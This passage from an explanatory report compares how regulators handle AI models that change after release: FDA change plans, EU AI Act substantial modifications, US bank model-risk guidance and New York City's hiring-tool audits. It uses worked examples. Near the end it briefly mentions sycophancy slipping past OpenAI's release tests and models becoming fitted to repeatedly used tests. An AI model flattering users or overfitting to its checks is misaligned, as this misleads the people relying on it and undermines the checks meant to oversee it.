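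The 5.4% is also uncertain. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. If Dabek and colleagues counted all of those devices and plans, only 15 of their other 626 devices, from 2023 and 2025, had a plan. Makers are unlikely to have largely lost interest just after the FDA finalised its guidance, so the two teams probably counted devices or plans differently, but both found that most devices had no plan.

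Low use doesn't prove that plans work badly or that the FDA turns them down. Plans are optional, and a maker doesn't need one if it doesn't intend to retrain its model or expects to make only minor changes. The FDA also authorised many of the 794 devices before the guidance was final. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), by an international group of device regulators, warns that preparing a plan takes time and money and can delay a launch. It suggests that a maker worried about delay submit the plan with its first change to the device instead. Dabek and colleagues call low use a possible missed opportunity, but acknowledge that nobody has identified the barriers.

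Without a change plan, many makers leave the model alone. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, describes devices on the market as generally locked and notes that makers do not have to report gradual decline to the FDA's database of adverse events. A locked model can therefore get steadily worse without appearing there. In Europe, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead makers to sell a model that never changes. The reform would add change plans to EU device law, but these would help only with changes that a maker can foresee when it applies.

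### What counts as a substantial modification

The EU AI Act also exempts planned changes from a new review. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring tools and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually its developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers of hiring or credit tools do this check themselves, so a new assessment of such a tool is not an independent audit, although the authorities can investigate later.

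Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes such a change needs a new conformity assessment. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance, at the initial assessment, and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

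Other articles deal with the evidence that a provider needs in order to notice a change:

- Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically, including those that help to identify a substantial modification. Providers and the organisations using the system must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A rejected applicant who complains after 18 months may find that the logs no longer exist.
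- Article 15(4) requires the developers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It doesn't prescribe a method. For a hiring tool, a company could use exploration and interview some randomly chosen low-ranked applicants.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life and, where relevant, to examine how the system interacts with other AI systems.

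*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed a plan for future changes must be. If a vague plan is enough, a provider could exempt almost any update by writing "periodic retraining" in its documentation, but if authorities demand exact limits, few providers will be able to foresee their changes well enough to benefit from the exemption.

These rules don't apply to high-risk systems yet. In May 2026, the EU's Council and Parliament agreed on an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves the start to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and the Act's other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Omnibus still awaited formal adoption in June. By then, the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk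 but was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Article 111 gives providers another reason to freeze their models, because a system already on the market when the rules take effect generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

### One hiring tool, five changes

CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, received support or input for the project from its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. It illustrates the rules with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then also uses the tool to decide on promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment covered none of them. The retailer would then become the provider of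 the modified system and would have to carry out the new assessment itself.

Smaller changes are harder to classify, and CERRE does not say how to classify four of them. The last column gives the question whose answer seems likely to decide each case.

| Change | Who makes it | What the answer probably depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tool for all the retailer's jobs | Retailer | Whether the purpose that the vendor assessed includes those jobs |
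| Refitting it on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | Whether the vendor planned for refits and the results stay within its limits |
| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off | Retailer | Whether the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| Replacing the general-purpose model inside the tool | Vendor | Whether the vendor planned for a replacement and how far the results change |

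Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of men and 27% of women, so the women's rate is 90% of the men's. The vendor's plan allows the retailer to refit the model every January as long as this ratio stays above 85%. After the next refit, the tool shortlists 31% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 77%. This refit is outside the plan, and the change is large enough that it may well affect compliance. A refit with a ratio of 88% would have required no new assessment. If the vendor had no plan for refits, the retailer would have to judge for itself whether the shift mattered, and it could become the provider without realising it.

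A retailer that only lowers the cut-off changes who gets interviews without changing the model's weights or training data. The vendor made the cut-off adjustable, so it could reasonably have tested the full range of settings it offers.

The vendor may have little choice about replacing the underlying model. In Facchini's audit, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice before retiring models. A vendor would have that long to choose a successor, test it and perhaps repeat the conformity assessment. It could specify in advance a set of past applications for testing any replacement, and the largest difference in shortlisting rates that the replacement may cause. But this plan would cover a model that doesn't exist yet, and authorities may not accept switching to it as a change the vendor has foreseen.

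Testing an update can raise a legal question. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules, including ones on registration and consent. CERRE notes that an A/B test of a new version on live users might count as either development or deployment of a modified system. Shadow mode should carry less legal risk because it affects nobody.

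CERRE argues that routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. As a safeguard, it suggests that authorities could require a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. The check would need a fixed reference version, as with bio-creep.

### Four hospital systems in a chain

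In another of CERRE's examples, no single system has changed substantially, but patients may still be less safe. A hospital uses four systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk. Its score goes to a second system that advises on anaesthetic doses and a third that monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. The ward system uses stricter alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest, to limit false alarms. A fourth system uses the ward system's output in allocating beds.

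The vendor of the surgical score recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and the score becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose that, as a result, 60 of every 1,000 patients move from the high-risk class to a lower one. The ward system has not changed, but it now applies looser thresholds to these patients. If ten of the 60 deteriorate, and the system catches 90% of deteriorating patients with strict thresholds but 60% with loose ones, it misses four of them instead of one.

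Article 72 covers interactions between AI systems, but the vendor of the surgical score may not know which other products use it. The hospital knows, because it connected them. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor those systems and inform providers of risks, but CERRE finds no clear answer to who is responsible for the whole chain. Before accepting the update, the hospital could run the old and new scores through the other systems on last month's patients. It would need notice of the update and temporary access to both versions. It would also have to record the version of the surgical score with each ward alarm, since the ward system's own version number would not change.

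### US banks decide for themselves

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that US banks had used since 2011, with SR 26-2. Under the new guidance, when a bank revalidates a model (checks again that it works as expected) depends on the model's purpose, the frequency and extent of changes, and practical limits such as missing data. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but it may use the model before validation if the business need is urgent and it adds safeguards, such as restricting the model's use.

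Monitoring should establish whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If the model doesn't, the bank may adjust its outputs, recalibrate it or rebuild it. How closely a bank monitors a model depends on how much money and which decisions rely on it. For example, a lender could reasonably fully validate each quarterly refit of its main scorecard but only track a minor marketing model.

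The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the supplier withholds the code. The bank should understand the model, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and document and justify any changes made to suit its business.

The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An auditor can use SR 26-2 as a list of sensible questions but can't fail a bank for not following it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

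The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. The regulators expect each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems. The guidance is therefore less specific for a mortgage chatbot built on a hosted language model, which can change without the bank's knowledge, than for a scorecard that the bank refits itself. In April, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

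### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of these, then divides each rate by the highest rate. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

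The law doesn't require a new audit when a model is retrained. If a December audit of the retailer's tool finds a ratio of 90%, and the January refit lowers the ratio to 77%, the employer can rely on the December audit for another eleven months. The employer must also publish the tool's distribution date, which the city defines as the date the employer began using it. An applicant can't tell from that date which version the auditor tested.

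Auditors normally work from records of real applicants, which may come from several versions of a model. Suppose an employer refits its hiring tool every quarter, and the numbers of men and women applying stay the same. The tool selects 30% of men and 27% of women in each of the first three quarters, then 31% and 24% in the last. For the whole year, the rates are 30.25% and 26.25%, so women are selected at 87% of the rate for men. That ratio was 90% for the earlier versions and is 77% for the one still in use. Auditors could report each version separately, but the smaller samples would make the results less certain.

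### Audits by date and audits by change

A yearly audit is easy to enforce because anyone can check its date. It also catches problems that arise while a model's weights stay the same, as when alerts from the Department of Veterans Affairs' risk score became less accurate. Employers can predict the cost and can't avoid the audit by describing a major update as maintenance.

The one-year interval between audits is arbitrary. If harmful updates occur at random times and only the yearly audit can reveal them, each one stays in use for six months on average before the next audit. Facchini's findings suggest that even a year may be too long for hosted models.

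An audit triggered by change can happen before the new version affects anyone. But someone has to notice the change and admit that it matters, and this is usually the company that would pay for the audit. A model that becomes outdated without being updated also never triggers an audit. The best rule for a scorecard or hiring tool is therefore to require a new audit after a significant change or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. The period can be longer for a frozen model than for one that its owner refits every month, if the population is also fairly stable.

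### 1,752 versions a year

Neither approach can keep up with the fastest updates. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows up to 1,752 versions a year, or 67 during a two-week audit. If every change triggered a new audit, many more would come due before auditors finished the first.

A company can still run automatic tests on every version. These give the most direct evidence about the model users will get, but only for the properties someone thought to test. With an error budget of 5% for the year, the company would have to run each of the 1,752 tests at a significance level of about 0.003%, which takes nearly four times as many cases as a single test at 5%. It would also need fresh cases regularly, because a model can gradually become fitted to a test that developers use to select every version.

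An auditor could examine the updating process instead. For example, the auditor could check whether the company followed its own rules in 59 randomly chosen past releases. If it did in all 59, the auditor can be 95% confident that the company broke its rules in fewer than 5% of releases. The auditor could also put 20 deliberately harmful versions of the model through the release tests. If the tests block all 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that the tests would miss fewer than about 14% of similar faults. However, faults that nobody anticipated will differ from the ones the auditor planted. Before April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and leaving one out would not have broken any rule, so an audit of this kind might have found the process in good order.

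The remaining option is to limit how far the model may move from the last version that an auditor examined. In the lender's case, a limit of 3% on changed decisions in each group kept a four-point gap in approval rates from exceeding ten points. If a new checkpoint came every five hours and each changed a different 0.02% of decisions, the model would reach that limit after 150 checkpoints, or about a month, and would then need a new audit. But good updates count toward the limit just as bad ones do, and the method doesn't suit most chatbots and coding assistants.

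For a scorecard or hiring tool, limiting what may change and testing each version gives the strongest assurance, because an outsider can tell how much an earlier finding still guarantees. For a hosted assistant that changes several times a day, an audit of the updating process is probably the only kind that would stay useful for long. Such an audit is weaker evidence about any particular answer, so the provider would also have to log which version produced each answer. A change plan for a medical device combines parts of all three approaches, since the FDA reviews the process in advance, the maker tests each version, and the plan limits what may change.

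### When the supplier makes the change

The rules also differ on who is responsible for a supplier's changes. A medical device maker is responsible to the FDA for its updates, including those it makes for a single hospital. IMDRF notes that such local changes may not be allowed everywhere.

Under the EU AI Act, responsibility for a changed system depends on who changed it. A vendor that replaces the model inside its hiring tool remains the provider and must decide whether to assess the tool again. If a retailer using the tool substantially modifies it, the retailer becomes the provider, and the vendor must give it the information and technical access it needs for the assessment. CERRE finds no direct duty in the Act for the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification. The vendor could therefore release an update designed for the original tool without knowing that the retailer now uses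 it for promotions.

A company that connects a hosted general-purpose language model to a program that ranks CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never changes the model. It then has to answer for the effects of updates it doesn't control. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide, but CERRE considers it unclear how far this applies to a supplier that has prohibited high-risk uses. It is also unclear how the rules apply when staff only use a general assistant to summarise CVs. Nobody has assessed the assistant for hiring, so a change to it can't be judged against an earlier assessment.

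US banks and New York employers have simpler rules. A bank remains responsible for the models it buys, and an employer must make sure that its hiring tool has a current audit, even if the vendor commissioned it. An affected person can therefore complain to the bank or employer directly, but that organisation may know less about an update than the supplier does and be unable to explain what happened.

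Much therefore depends on the contract. A retailer could require 90 days' notice of any new version, an identifier with every score, and access to the old version until it has compared the two on its own applicants. The vendor can promise this only if its own supplier does the same, and none of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed a stable model. To keep such a promise, a vendor may have to run a model whose weights it can store, even if a hosted model would be more accurate.
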